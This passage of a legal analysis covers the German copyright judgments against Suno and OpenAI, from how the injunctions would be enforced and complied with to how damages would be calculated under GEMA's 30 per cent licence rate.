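GEMA can easily afford the security, but its possible liability is much larger. If it enforces a prohibition and the appeal court overturns the judgment, GEMA has to compensate the company for the resulting loss, even if the loss exceeds the security. Suppose Suno earned 5 per cent of its revenue in Germany (an invented share), or $15 million a year, and shut down there for 18 months. It would lose $22.5 million in revenue, and GEMA might have to compensate it for the lost profit.

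OpenAI asked for a higher security on similar grounds, saying it would have to shut down its models until the appeal hearing. The court replied that OpenAI could limit the damage by training a new model, which OpenAI had said takes six months. OpenAI had also estimated its lost profit only as a flat percentage of its subscription margin, without explaining whether it had deducted the costs it would save.

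Enforcing the prohibitions would be much less risky for GEMA if it first won before the Munich Higher Regional Court. If the Federal Court of Justice then overturned that judgment, GEMA would generally only have to return what it had received. GEMA therefore has a good reason to wait for the Higher Regional Court's ruling before enforcing them.

Disclosure is better suited to early enforcement, because producing revenue figures costs a company little and the figures would help GEMA negotiate. Suno could ask the appeal court to suspend the order, arguing that disclosure cannot be undone. No published source reports that GEMA has enforced either judgment or that a court has suspended enforcement.

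### What a company would have to change

The four prohibitions against Suno cover copying the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in a model in Germany, offering them to the public there through the model, and reproducing them in output. The usual technical measures would deal with different parts of this:

| Measure | What it would achieve | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
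| Filtering prompts and outputs | Fewer copies in the output | The songs stay in the model |
| Blocking users in Germany and removing the model from German servers | No storage, offer or output in Germany | Suno could still use the songs for training in the United States |
| Withdrawing versions 3.5 and 4 | Ends the use of the two models in the case | Other models may contain the same songs |
| Training a new model without the six songs | Complies with all four prohibitions once it replaces the old models | Other GEMA songs may be in the new model |

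Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says a developer may need several measures, including filters, licences and retraining. Hogan Lovells describes the order against OpenAI as covering storage in Germany. OpenAI runs its models on servers in several European countries, so it could comply with that part of the order by moving the models out of Germany, but it would still have to stop ChatGPT from giving the lyrics to users there.

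The court gave OpenAI no transitional period. It also refused to let OpenAI pay compensation instead of stopping, an option that German copyright law reserves for infringers who were not at fault. The judges considered OpenAI at least negligent because it had known since 2021 that its models memorised training data.

A German injunction also covers later conduct that is essentially the same as the conduct it prohibits, so a company cannot avoid it by giving its model a new version number. If Suno's v6 had memorised "Rasputin", GEMA could ask for a fine.

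### Suno's changes since the ruling

On 9 September, Suno launched v6 and announced that it would retire all its earlier models. Versions 3.5 and 4 were still running when the court ruled in July. Once Suno retires them, GEMA will have much less to gain from enforcing the prohibitions.

The ruling was probably not the main reason for the change, because Suno had already agreed to license music from Warner in November 2025. But training a new model from scratch does more to solve the problem than filtering an old one, if Suno left out the six songs or obtained rights to the compositions as well as the recordings.

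Suno's lyrics filter came much earlier. In February 2025, only weeks after GEMA sued, a Reddit user was surprised that Suno had started to show an error message when they entered original lyrics. This supports GEMA's claim that the filter was not in place when it sued, and the lawsuit may have prompted Suno to introduce it.

Retiring the old models does not cancel the injunction. German courts presume that a company that has infringed a right will do so again, and to rebut that presumption the company normally has to promise to pay a penalty for any repeat infringement. Retiring the models also does not affect what Suno owes for past infringement.

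### From disclosure to a sum of money

Three steps remain before Suno has to pay damages:

1. Suno discloses how much it used the four songs for which GEMA seeks damages, and what revenue it earned from this. For its conduct in Germany, the period begins on 1 July 2023, the month in which Suno released a test version of its generator. For the training in the United States, there is no starting date.
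2. GEMA calculates its claim from these figures.
3. If Suno does not pay, GEMA sues for that sum. If they disagree about whether GEMA's tariff is reasonable, they normally have to go to the arbitration board first.

OpenAI has to make a similar disclosure for nine lyrics. The disclosure for its American company starts from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the disclosure for its Irish company starts from 14 December 2023, when that company took over the service in Europe.

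German law lets GEMA base damages on its own loss, the infringer's profit or a licence analogy, which is the fee reasonable parties would have agreed for a licence. GEMA would have to show what it would have earned without the infringement to claim its own loss. A claim for Suno's profit may bring in little if Suno spends most of its revenue on growth. The licence analogy avoids both problems, because Suno owes a fee even if it made no profit and would never have agreed to buy a licence.

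This connects the lawsuits to the 30 per cent of net income that GEMA charges for its licence. In simplified form:

damages = relevant net income × licence rate × share due to the songs in the case

If Suno had earned €20 million in Germany since July 2023 (an invented figure), a licence for GEMA's whole repertoire would have cost €6 million at GEMA's rate. But GEMA is claiming damages for only four songs, and Suno trained on millions of recordings. If the fee were split equally among one million recordings, the four songs would account for €24. If each of the four counted a thousand times as much as an average recording, they would account for €24,000.

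GEMA could reasonably reply that nobody would license "Daddy Cool" to an AI company for €6, and ask for a separate fee for each hit. It could also argue that all of Suno's German income is relevant, because every subscriber paid for access to a model that contained the songs. Suno would probably answer that hardly any of them subscribed to hear "Daddy Cool". The order does not settle this, because it requires Suno to disclose the revenue it earned "from" the infringements but does not specify how to separate that revenue from the rest.

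The court based GEMA's legal costs for its warning letter to Suno on a value of €600,000, or €100,000 for each of the six songs. This figure mainly reflects GEMA's interest in stopping the infringements and is not an estimate of the damages.

American law applies to damages for the training in the United States. GEMA can claim either its actual loss and Suno's profit or statutory damages, which are amounts within a range set by law. It has not claimed statutory damages so far. The maximum is $150,000 per work, or $600,000 for the four songs, but these damages are normally available only if the owner registered the work in the United States before the infringement began.

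The sums for four songs may therefore be small for a company worth billions. The larger risk for Suno is a claim for the rest of GEMA's repertoire. GEMA says Suno admitted before the lawsuit that it had trained on other GEMA works. For those works, GEMA would still have to prove its rights and the infringements, but it could use any rate that a court had already accepted.

### Why a court need not accept 30 per cent

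German courts often use GEMA's tariffs to calculate damages, which gives its published rate some weight. But a tariff is good evidence of what reasonable parties would agree to mainly when customers pay it. No music generator is known to have taken GEMA's licence, so the 30 per cent rate shows only what GEMA wants. Without an established market price, the judges can estimate one.

The timing is another weakness. A licence analogy depends on what the parties would have agreed when the infringement began. GEMA presented its licence in September 2024, 14 months after the start of the period for which Suno owes damages in Germany. Suno says it had already finished collecting the six songs by then. GEMA can argue that the music was worth the same before it published a price, but it cannot show that the price existed then.

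Suno could also point out that songwriters and publishers receive only about 15 per cent of the net income from streaming. In the example above, that rate would halve the fee for the whole repertoire to €3 million.

Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe might be better evidence, but their prices are secret and Suno signed them after the infringements began. If they cover mainly recordings, a court would also have to work out what the compositions are worth.

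GEMA could strengthen its position by selling licences before a court sets the damages. Even a few licences at 30 per cent would help if the companies signed them freely and used music much as Suno does. Discounted licences would bring in money sooner, but Suno could cite the lower price in court.

GEMA may also ask for more than the ordinary licence fee, but Suno would probably owe no more than a reasonable fee plus interest. German courts have let GEMA charge double when someone plays music in public without a licence, because it has to pay people to look for such cases. They have generally refused to extend this surcharge to other infringements. If infringers owe only the ordinary fee, an AI company has little financial reason to buy a licence before it loses in court, other than to avoid legal costs and the risk of an injunction.
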